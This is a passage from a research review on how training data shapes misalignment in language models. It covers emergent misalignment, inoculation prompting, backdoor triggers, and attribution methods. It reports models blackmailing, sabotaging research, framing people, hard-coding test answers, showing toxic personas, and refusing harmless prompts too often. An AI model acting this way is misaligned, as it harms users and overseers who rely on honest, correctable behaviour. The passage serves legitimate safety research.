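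It is unclear whether the synthetic pairs worked better because of their question-and-answer format or because of a language model's phrasing. Vetter's group suggests that fine-tuning links the assistant role to a persona the model already knows. A web page about a villain adds to what the model knows about villains, whereas a synthetic pair shows the assistant acting like one. Testing human-written answers to real questions, with the same content, would help separate the two explanations.

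Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, also found that the format of the training data strongly affects emergent misalignment. But they reject the idea that the model takes on an evil persona, and report that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona. Prompts drew more evil answers when the base model's representations of them were closer to the center of the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. They found no general direction for misalignment that carried over between models. If they are right, text about villains may explain less of the effect than the steering results suggest, because similarity to the fine-tuning data would largely determine which prompts produce misaligned answers.

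The failure of the human-written pages to produce the behavior also doesn't rule out that such text could contribute to it during pretraining. Training a finished assistant on 1,000 pages is very different from training a model on millions of similar pages before it has learned to be an assistant. Pretraining models with and without such text would test this directly, but Vetter's group could not afford to do so.

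### Adding and removing text about AI

Anthropic blames text about AI for the blackmail by its Claude 4 models. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude responded to the test scenario as if it were the beginning of a dramatic story, and acted as an AI in such a story would. As part of their evidence, they report that in a test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied mainly to the character named Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AIs also reduced misalignment, even though the stories did not target the situations in the tests.

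Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a firmer version that Anthropic posted on X, which gave the original source as "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This is plausible, but the experiments Kutasov and colleagues describe added good examples to a trained model rather than removing the bad ones from pretraining.

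*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did both. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens and mid-trained on another 50 billion. The first model used ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed documents that contained AI-related terms or that mentioned robots and other intelligent non-human entities alongside words like "kills" or "evil". They replaced the removed documents, about 9% of the pretraining data, with other text from the same corpus. The last two models used the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

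The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor must choose between making the successor faithful to the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the AI. The researchers wrote the synthetic documents around the scenarios in the 2,671 questions that came from articles and podcasts about AI safety. They held out the rest, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any assistant training.

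| Pretraining text | Questions used for the documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The comparison supports the idea that training text about AI affects how models predict an AI will behave. But adding billions of tokens about misaligned AIs had a small effect, and none on the held-out questions. Random guessing would score 50%, so the extra documents removed a slight tendency to choose the aligned option without creating a clear tendency to choose the other. Removing text about AI had a larger effect, and random guessing can't explain it because guessing would have moved the score toward 50%.

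Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. Doing both was only marginally better than adding good examples alone, and most of that gain disappeared after assistant training. This result fits the more general point in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) that the examples that most influenced a model in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. Even a perfect ranking of the text that made a model misbehave would not show that the best remedy was to write new examples.

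The benefit also lasted through later training. After identical supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose pretraining included documents about aligned AIs chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of harmless data hardly changed the models' scores. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training before supervised fine-tuning gave most of the benefit.

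Much of the improvement may come from how closely the documents resembled the test. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the hero a cheerful AI companion, but this helped much less than documents about the tested scenarios. Anthropic's stories did reduce misalignment, but the model was more capable and the stories were written to follow Claude's principles. The test questions are also simple. They measure which option a small model rates as more likely for an AI assistant, and a model could answer them well and still misbehave when acting on its own. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 processor-hours, so the researchers trained only one model per condition and couldn't measure how much results vary between runs.

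All four models still became broadly misaligned when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports, and no kind of pretraining text gave consistent protection. The model trained on little text about AI, for example, recommended that society strictly enforce gender roles. Text about evil AIs is therefore not necessary for emergent misalignment. This doesn't contradict Vetter's results, because the filter targeted machines and other non-human characters and would have kept most stories about human villains and most sarcastic blog posts.

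### Why knowledge is easier to remove than a disposition

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* shows that filtering can work well when the target is knowledge. The researchers extracted a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on biology relevant to biological weapons. They flagged every pretraining document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. The simplest version removed all of these. A more selective version ran a small classifier on the flagged mid-training documents and removed only those classified as hazardous, about 5% of the mid-training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

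On questions about the hazardous material without answer choices, the filtered models did no better than random guessing, and their general abilities did not suffer. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that trains a finished model to scramble its activations when a dangerous topic comes up. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of deliberate fine-tuning on hazardous biology, more than ten times as much as earlier defenses. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection for a model that can search the web.

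Filtering has worked less well against toxicity and compliance with harmful requests. EleutherAI cites two studies in which models pretrained on text filtered to remove toxic or harmful content were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than models pretrained on unfiltered text. EleutherAI also tested one of these filtered models and found that it did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

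The researchers suspect that the difference arises because models learn scientific knowledge and dispositions in different ways. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, and a model that has never read a laboratory procedure will struggle to work it out. A model can pick up a disposition such as hostility from almost any text about people. Hazardous biology is also easy to find by its technical terms, but a keyword search would not link text about a man dying in the desert to an assistant's refusal to be shut down.

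A model may also need some exposure to bad behavior to learn to avoid it. This could explain an odd result from Tice and colleagues. The model that had read extra documents about misaligned AIs was the most misaligned of the four models before assistant training, but afterwards it was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behavior easier for later training to target. Many of the documents about aligned AIs also mentioned harmful actions, describing an AI that considered one and decided against it.

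## Linking training data to mechanisms inside the model

An influence ranking can identify the bad advice that most misaligns a model, but it doesn't explain why bad advice about cars affects answers on other topics. Paulo and colleagues had such a ranking but no convincing explanation for it. Interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, can show which internal features became stronger during fine-tuning, but usually not which examples were responsible. Several groups have tried to combine the two methods, mostly in small models and on harmless skills.

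### What bad advice changes inside GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the base model's activations, then searched for features that became more active during fine-tuning, much as Vetter and colleagues later did. From the 1,000 features whose activity increased the most, they selected the ten that most strongly misaligned the original model when added to its activations. They also checked that subtracting these features made the fine-tuned models behave better.

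The strongest of the ten, which the researchers named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

These features suggest how narrow training could have broad effects. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious. When the model is then fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice, strengthening a malicious character lowers the loss by making such outputs more likely, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. Consistent with this account, versions of o3-mini that had been rewarded for wrong answers in reinforcement learning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or a similar character in their written reasoning.

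But a single persona explains only part of the misbehavior. Models trained on different bad data misbehaved in different ways, and no model's behavior matched the effect of steering with any one feature. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate the sarcasm features, while subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement.

Training on bad advice also weakens some features, as Vetter and colleagues saw in open models. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes one such feature, which is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. Many of the weakened features caused only limited misalignment when the researchers suppressed them in the original model. OpenAI therefore regards the weakened features as protecting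 against misalignment and the toxic persona as actively causing it.

### The toxic persona as a warning sign

In the fine-tuned models that Wang and colleagues examined, the change in the toxic-persona feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The feature could also reveal a problem before the model's behavior did. The researchers mixed correct and incorrect examples in datasets of 6,000. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature was already clearly more active with 5% incorrect examples, when the misalignment score was still zero. It also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks but scored zero on the same misalignment test.

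A developer could monitor the feature's activation during training and inspect the data when the activation rises. The feature alone doesn't identify the responsible examples, but it can serve as the target of an influence function, as in Concept Influence.

The researchers call this a relatively easy case. They already knew what the misbehavior was and had prompts that produced it. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so the misaligned features were likely to be among those that changed most. As a partial test of a harder case, they repeated the comparison using only the fine-tuning data instead of the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that increased most, but someone who didn't know what to look for would have had to recognize them in that list.

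According to OpenAI, fine-tuning a misaligned model on correct answers weakens the persona feature. The good examples don't have to cover the subject that caused the problem. For the model misaligned by insecure code, 35 small training steps on correct health advice lowered the misalignment score to 0.5%, almost as low as the score after the same number of steps on secure code. But the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. This suggests that unrelated good data mainly suppresses the broad persona and leaves more of the original habit in place than related data does. On a wider set of tests, rates of some kinds of misbehavior had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps.

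### Traces that reveal the training subject

Interpretability can sometimes reveal what a model was trained on without access to the data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned to have an unusual property, such as belief in a false fact or emergent misalignment. They ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning, then averaged the difference in activations across the texts at each of the first five token positions.

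They interpreted the difference by translating it into words and by using it to steer the model. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks.

The researchers then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases when it could ask the models five questions, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask 50 but had no information about activations. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The agent found this preference from the activation results alone, though someone reading the lists would not have suspected it.

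Minder's group suspects that these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking whatever the text is about. To test this, the researchers replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference with the original model's values. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested, and the loss on ordinary text fell in two.

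Adding ordinary text to the training data made the traces much weaker. One ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples already had a substantial effect, and the agent generally failed when there were equal amounts of both. In some cases the model also learned the intended false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

This matters for most of the experiments on planted faults, because their datasets are just as narrow. The warning at 5% bad data came from datasets that consisted entirely of code or entirely of health advice. It is still unknown whether the toxic-persona feature would react as early if the same bad examples made up a small part of a varied chat dataset.

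### Attributing a component instead of an answer

Some researchers use attribution to find the training data that produced a particular part of the model. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) studies induction heads, small components that help a model continue repeated patterns. If the text contains "Kaj Strand" and later "Kaj", an induction head makes "Strand" more likely as the next word.

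Their method uses EK-FAC but changes the influence function in two ways. It measures influence on a score for how well the component does its job, and it computes the gradients and the Hessian over only the component's weights.

They applied this to Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, scoring all the training data from the period in which the heads formed. They then repeated that period of training with up to 10% of the examples removed or duplicated. Removing the highest-ranked examples delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random examples had almost no effect. The highest-ranked examples were full of repetition and included XML, LaTeX and strings like "AczgAczgAczg".

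The changes also affected the model's behavior. Models usually predict later words in a long text better than early ones because they have more context to draw on. This advantage grew or shrank together with the induction heads, which supports the theory that the heads contribute to it.

But removing the examples mostly affected when the heads formed. The altered models eventually reached similar scores to one another, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95% of the examples during part of the period. Chen and colleagues conclude that induction heads come from the training data as a whole. If an unsafe mechanism formed in the same way, a developer who deleted its most influential examples might only delay it slightly.

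The findings transferred well between models, unlike Paulo's rankings of bad advice. The researchers took the 2,000 top examples for the smallest model, had a language model describe their patterns, and generated new text with the same structure. Adding this text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10% to 16% at the end of the period. For the largest model, the new text worked better than text based on that model's own top examples.

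The team also computed rankings for OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain them. None of the retraining experiments involved an unsafe behavior. The method also needs a component that researchers already understand well enough to score, and no one has identified such a component for deception or sycophancy.

### Attributing a rule for refusing requests

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) try to avoid that requirement by building a simple statistical model of a behavior and attributing changes in the statistical model to training examples. They test the method on refusal in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

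They started with 75 sparse autoencoder features whose activations differed between harmful and harmless prompts. A ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, then predicted the log-probability that the model would answer "I can't" from these features:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

X contains the feature activations for each prompt, Y contains the log-probabilities of refusal, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each coefficient in W describes how one feature relates to refusal. The researchers then simulated a single training step on each of 200 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. Each step changes both X and Y, and the formula converts these changes into a change in W.

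A training example often affected features that had little to do with its subject. One example, a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog, strengthened the intended link between violent scenes and refusal, but it also tied refusal more closely to requests about religious and ethnic groups, everyday editing, and trivia. Another example, a refusal of a sexual question, had its most unusual effect on a feature for general, harmless requests. Such examples might teach a model to refuse too much.

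To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the model on all 200 examples and on two filtered versions, one with removals chosen by an automatic rule and the other with removals chosen by a person who reviewed the flagged examples. An LLM judge graded answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The refusal counts in the table follow from the accuracy, precision and recall that Habibi and colleagues report.

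| Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 |
| Filtered automatically | 96 | 36 |
| Filtered after human review | 96 | 28 |

The automatic filter made almost no difference. Human review prevented ten mistaken refusals but led to one missed refusal. Even then, the model refused seven times as many harmless prompts as it had before fine-tuning. The study did not compare either filter with removing examples at random, and each result comes from a single training run. The filtered datasets also had a different balance of refusals and helpful answers. If the reviewers mostly removed refusals, deleting the same number of refusals at random might have worked as well.

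The regression also describes the model poorly. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it correctly predicted whether the model would refuse for 69.6% of prompts, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for 68.0%. It beat guessing by more on a balanced set of harmful prompts, with 63.9% against 50%. The study is still one of the few attempts to trace a safety behavior through a model's internal features to individual training examples and then retrain. For now, Habibi and colleagues recommend the method for choosing which examples a person should review.

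Scoring whole examples may also be too coarse. *TAME* (2026) points out that work on emergent misalignment has identified internal features and influential examples, but not which tokens in the training responses carry the harmful signal. It proposes a method to find and mask those tokens.

### Influence functions without the Hessian

Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a model during training. Much of this work comes from the research group Timaeus, which uses a different kind of influence function. In a large neural network, the loss is completely flat in many directions, so the Hessian has no inverse and EK-FAC needs damping.

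Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse Hessian with a covariance:

influence = −Cov(ℓ(w), φ(w))

Here ℓ(w) is the loss on the training example, φ(w) is the target behavior, and the covariance runs over many sets of weights w sampled near the trained model, favoring those that fit the training data well. Weighting an example more heavily in training would shift the sample toward weights on which that example's loss is low. If the behavior is stronger at those weights, its average rises. The covariance is then negative, and the minus sign makes the influence positive.

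The earlier model with a single weight θ and the data 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 shows why this needs no inverse. The sampled values of θ center on 2, and their variance is 1/5 because the five points have a total curvature of 5. Near θ = 2, the loss on the 6 falls by 4 for each unit that θ rises. The covariance of that loss with θ is therefore −4 × 1/5 = −0.8, and the influence of the 6 on θ is 0.8. This version adds up the losses instead of averaging them, so deleting the 6 changes the weight on its loss by −1. The predicted change in θ is therefore −0.8, the same as the Hessian formula gave.

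The variance of the samples replaces the inverse curvature, because samples spread widely in directions where the loss is flat and stay close together where it curves sharply. In completely flat directions they would drift without limit, so Kreer and colleagues add a pull toward the trained weights, which acts much like damping.

They draw the samples by continuing to train the finished model with random noise added to each step. At intervals they record the loss on every example of interest, which also gives separate scores for individual tokens with little extra computation. In principle, the formula could use an LLM judge's scores directly, since it requires only the value of φ at each sample and not its gradient. But that would require generating and grading answers from thousands of slightly different models, and Kreer's group used only losses as targets.

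On a small image classifier, the method predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC but took around five times as long. On language models with billions of parameters, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC for a small job, scoring 400 text sequences against 18 queries. The researchers could not check the accuracy of those scores because retraining such large models would have taken too much compute. In a retraining test on a smaller language model, a fine-tuned Pythia with 14 million parameters, EK-FAC was more accurate, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of sampling weights for language models. They did not test the method on an unsafe behavior.

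### Influence that changes during training

The covariance is well defined at any point in training, so researchers can follow an example's influence over time. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) predicted that this influence would sometimes peak or change sign as a model learns something new.

Suppose a model is moving from an old solution to a new one, and a share π of the sampled weights already belongs to the new one. The covariance then has two parts:

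Cov(ℓ, φ) = average covariance within each solution + π(1 − π) × (change in ℓ) × (change in φ)

The changes are the differences in average loss and average behavior between the two solutions. If the new solution lowers the example's loss by 2 and raises φ by 0.5, the product of the changes is −1. The second part then contributes 0.09 to the influence when 10% of the weights are in the new solution and 0.25 when 50% are, and it disappears after the transition. If the first part has the opposite sign, the total influence can change from negative to positive and back.

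Lee's group tested this on a small network that learned the properties of plants and animals. The network first separated animals from plants, then mammals from birds. Training on a dog at first helped it learn about sparrows, because both are animals. Later, when the network had to tell mammals from birds, training on the dog made learning about sparrows harder. Retraining without the dog gave the same pattern. Leaving out an item briefly did the most damage when its influence was at its peak.

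Early in the training of Pythia language models, learning from opening brackets helped the model learn closing brackets and vice versa, but each soon began to hinder learning of the other. The influence of repeated word patterns on one another began to rise after 128 training steps and peaked at around 30,000, in line with earlier findings on when induction heads develop. In another small language model, giving these patterns more weight just as the induction heads began to form made the heads develop much faster than giving them more weight earlier.

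These results come from grammar, repetition and a toy dataset. If unsafe behaviors develop in similar stages, an influence ranking computed on the finished model could place the examples that started the behavior too low or give their influence the wrong sign. Methods that add up influence over many checkpoints could also miss these examples, because positive and negative effects might cancel. A developer who sees sycophancy rise sharply between two checkpoints would do better to compute influence over that interval.

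### From measuring structure to choosing data

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a related quantity, the susceptibility, which measures how one component of a model responds to the training data. It uses the same kind of covariance, but the target is the model's overall loss and only the component's weights vary. A negative susceptibility suggests that the component helps predict a given token in its context, and a positive one suggests that it works against that prediction.

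In a 3-million-parameter language model, the pattern of susceptibilities distinguished the induction heads from other components. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used susceptibilities to sort tokens from a 14-million-parameter model into 510 interpretable clusters, such as grammatical patterns and mathematical notation. Half of the clusters matched sparse autoencoder features, so two different methods found some of the same structure.

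Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run the calculation in reverse to choose data that will produce a desired structure. If the matrix χ holds the susceptibilities, a small change in the data dh changes the structure by dμ = χ dh. The smallest data change that comes closest to a desired dμ is then

dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix doesn't have one.

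They first used this to control induction heads in the 3-million-parameter model. Giving zero weight to the tokens most closely tied to the heads almost entirely prevented the heads from forming. The effect was much stronger than Chen's group got by deleting examples, probably because it suppressed the relevant tokens throughout training instead of removing a tenth of the examples for a short period. Quadrupling the tokens' weight made the heads form sooner, and the model often developed three instead of one or two.

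Their other experiment is closer to a safety problem because its models behave identically on the training data but differently elsewhere. Small models learned to judge whether brackets were correctly nested. A model could fit the training data equally well by checking the nesting or by checking only whether there were as many opening brackets as closing ones. Sequences such as "))((", which were missing from the training data, reveal which rule a model has learned.

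The theory behind the method predicts that training favors whichever rule leaves more room to vary the weights without raising the loss. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for examples that would reduce this room for one rule but not the other. They generated more examples of each kind and trained 100 models on each dataset. On the original data, the models judged the revealing sequences correctly 31% of the time on average. Data meant to discourage the nesting rule lowered this to 0.4%, and data meant to discourage counting raised it to 49.7%. Both rules gave the same answer on every added example, so the labels favored neither rule.

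The dataset designed to discourage counting made the nesting rule easier to learn, instead of making the counting rule harder to learn as the researchers had planned. They suggest that the formula may not hold for changes this large, because it assumes very small changes to the data.

None of these experiments on susceptibilities involved an unsafe behavior. To find the useful examples in the bracket task, Wang and Murfet also needed fully trained models that had learned each rule, and a test to tell them apart. A developer who wanted to steer training away from deception would similarly need models already known to be honest or deceptive.

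## Changing the data by removing, rewriting and adding examples

Researchers who test attribution by retraining a model usually delete the highest-ranked examples. A developer can also rewrite those examples, change their prompts, or add new examples. These changes can have large effects even when deletion has almost none.

### What each change does to the training signal

A training example affects the model through g, the gradient of the loss on its response. The table shows how each change alters that contribution.

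| Change | What the example contributes |
|---|---|
| Delete it | Nothing |
| Lower its weight | αg, with α between 0 and 1 |
| Penalize it, as IF-Guide does with toxic tokens | −g |
| Rewrite its response | g′, the gradient for the new response |
| Change its prompt | The gradient for the same response in a new context |
| Add other examples | g, alongside the gradients of the new examples |

Influence functions estimate the effect of small changes in an example's weight, so they are little guide to the effect of rewriting or adding examples. Suppose an example's response makes a model slightly less willing to admit ignorance, with an influence of −0.1 on some scale. Deleting the example would gain 0.1, while replacing its response with one whose influence is +2 would gain 2.1. The rewrite can gain more because it removes the old response's effect and can also teach the opposite behavior.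 Swapping labels in OLMo 2's preference data had a similar advantage over removing pairs.

### Rewriting the highest-ranked responses

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several of these changes on the same examples. Their main target behavior was abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as "When will AI take over the world?" They used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 SFT examples by their influence on the probability of abstaining answers to 300 held-out questions. They then took the 1,600 examples (2.5%) at the top of the ranking, which should strengthen abstention, and the 1,600 at the bottom, which should weaken it.

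The researchers deleted these examples, doubled their weight or replaced their responses with stock sentences that either declined to answer or agreed to help. They retrained four base models after each change. As a control, they made the same changes to randomly chosen examples. They also kept the order of the data fixed.

Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight did not reliably work better than doing the same to random examples, and sometimes moved the abstention rate in the wrong direction. Trying other weights, or varying the number of examples between 800 and 3,200, didn't help. Rewriting the responses as abstentions worked much better. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

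| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting the responses as agreement to help lowered abstention, again by more than the same change to random examples.

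However, the models did not become better at judging when to abstain. In the larger OLMo 2, rewriting the bottom-ranked examples left overall accuracy at about 70%, so the model gained about as many mistaken abstentions as correct ones. Abstentions increased most on questions with unknown answers or false premises, the two kinds used for the ranking. On questions that lacked necessary context, the selected examples often did no better than random ones.

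In some of the bottom-ranked examples, the response gives an answer when it could have abstained. In one, a user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response confidently compares them. When Luo and colleagues replaced such responses with ones that abstain and recalculated the examples' influence, it changed from negative to positive.

They also selected examples with a probe for unanswerable questions. Rewriting the responses in those examples as abstentions had little effect, probably because many were abstentions already. The influence ranking was better at finding prompts where a new response would make a difference. On the smallest model, it also beat rankings by gradient cosine and by loss. The smallest model's ranking generally beat random selection on the other three models too.

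The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in the larger OLMo 2. Rewriting the top-ranked examples as refusals raised the model's safety score on one set of jailbreak prompts from 79.2% to 88.0%, compared with 79.5% for rewriting random examples. Deleting examples from either end of the ranking lowered the score slightly, to 78.4%. The rewritten data also made the model refuse too much. Its score on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look harmful, fell from 51.6% to 25.2%. The ranking made little difference when the aim was to make the model less safe. Replacing random responses with agreement cut the jailbreak score to 34.6%, almost as low as the 33.4% for top-ranked examples.

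A developer can therefore still use a ranking that fails a deletion test to decide where to intervene. Deleting an example may change nothing because many others demonstrate the same behavior, whereas rewriting its response demonstrates a different behavior that the rest of the data may lack. A successful rewrite is good evidence that the repair works, but only weak evidence that the old responses caused the behavior, since the new ones would train the model to abstain regardless of what they replaced.

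Abstention and refusal are also easy cases because one stock sentence can express the desired behavior, whereas correcting manipulative advice would require a new response for each prompt.

### Asking for the bad behavior during training

Inoculation prompting leaves the training responses unchanged but adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait. After training, the developer leaves the instruction out. Two groups tested this at about the same time. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began with a harmless example, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English but still often used capitals.

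They then tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The instruction almost eliminated the broad misalignment in all three. The models still learned the narrow behavior, including writing insecure code, so this instruction would not help a developer who wants secure code.

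Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising to the model, so training changes its general behavior less. Suppose the model gives the first Spanish word of a response a probability of 1%. Training pushes up that word's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, or 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 90%, that factor falls to 0.10. The instruction has to describe the trait. A similar instruction that mentioned writing code but not errors in the code failed to prevent misalignment.

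By the same reasoning, a bad instruction before a good response should strengthen what the model learns from that response. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on well-behaved responses reduced misalignment more when an instruction to be ruthless came before them.

Inoculation could also use an attribution ranking. Tan's group trained a model on responses that were half in Spanish and half in French, and added the Spanish instruction only to the Spanish half. The model then reliably answered in French. A developer could similarly add an instruction only to the highest-ranked examples. But a ranking isn't always necessary. In another test, half the data taught the model to misbehave when a prompt contained a secret trigger. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" greatly weakened the trigger's effect, even though it didn't name the trigger or mark the bad examples.

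Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether models still learn useful skills from inoculated data. In one experiment, every training response was a program that passed the visible test case by hard-coding the answer. When the training prompts included an instruction asking for such programs, Qwen 2 7B cheated less and solved more problems correctly than after ordinary training on the same data. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also did better than before training, probably because it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions.

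Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing an instruction by measuring, before training, how strongly each candidate brings out the behavior. In four of five cases, instructions that brought it out more strongly tended to be more effective, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The method failed in the fifth case, where the untrained model ignored the instructions. Small changes in wording can also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

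Inoculation also made two of six models more likely to misbehave when asked to, and one of these complied with harmful requests more often in general. Early experiments suggested that inoculation becomes less effective as training gets longer. A developer must know about the behavior beforehand to describe it.

Inoculation often leaves the misalignment in the model, where other prompts can bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models inoculated with the "evil assistant" instruction still gave misaligned answers under several other system prompts, including benign ones. Tan's group brought it back with the prompt "You write secure code".

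*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back the behavior more strongly when they produce activations close to those from the training instruction. Activation similarity predicted this better than similarity in wording, so a developer could use it to choose test prompts.

Changing the form of the instruction has not solved the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes tying bad behavior to an invented token, but prompts containing the token still raised misalignment, often when they negated the instruction. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a fix that further trains the inoculated model to give its normal answers even when the instruction is present.

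### Blocking a direction during training

Another way to keep the data unchanged is to intervene in the model's activations. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes an unwanted concept's direction from the activations during fine-tuning. If v is a direction of length 1, the activations a become

a − (v · a)v

With v = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (2, 1), the dot product is 2.0, and subtracting 2.0v from a leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. Later layers receive nothing along v from this layer, so training can't lower the loss by strengthening that direction here. The finished model runs without this subtraction.

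Runjin Chen's group added persona vectors for unwanted traits during training to reduce the pressure on the model to learn those traits. This resembles inoculation but uses a vector instead of an instruction.

Both methods depend on finding the right direction. If that direction also carries information needed for the task, blocking it could make the task harder to learn. If the trait involves several directions, as Vetter and colleagues' results suggest may be the case for misalignment, training could strengthen one that isn't blocked. Inoculation is simpler to apply because it doesn't require access to activations. Tan's group used it on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

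### Adding examples that carry over to new situations

Changing existing examples may not help when the fault comes from a gap in the data. Kutasov and colleagues believe such a gap caused Claude's blackmail, so they compared several kinds of additional training. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved afterwards, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

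| Added data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behavior in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples that showed the right action and the reasons for it were much more effective than examples that showed only the action. To produce the reasoning, the researchers instructed the model to weigh its ethical obligations, then removed the instruction before training.

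In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, so this data was the least like the tests. It was also the most efficient, and it produced the best result on overall misaligned behavior in a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Training on scenarios too similar to a test can therefore improve the score without fixing most of the problem.

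Response quality mattered more than prompt quality. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%. When only the revision of the prompts was skipped, the rate was 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

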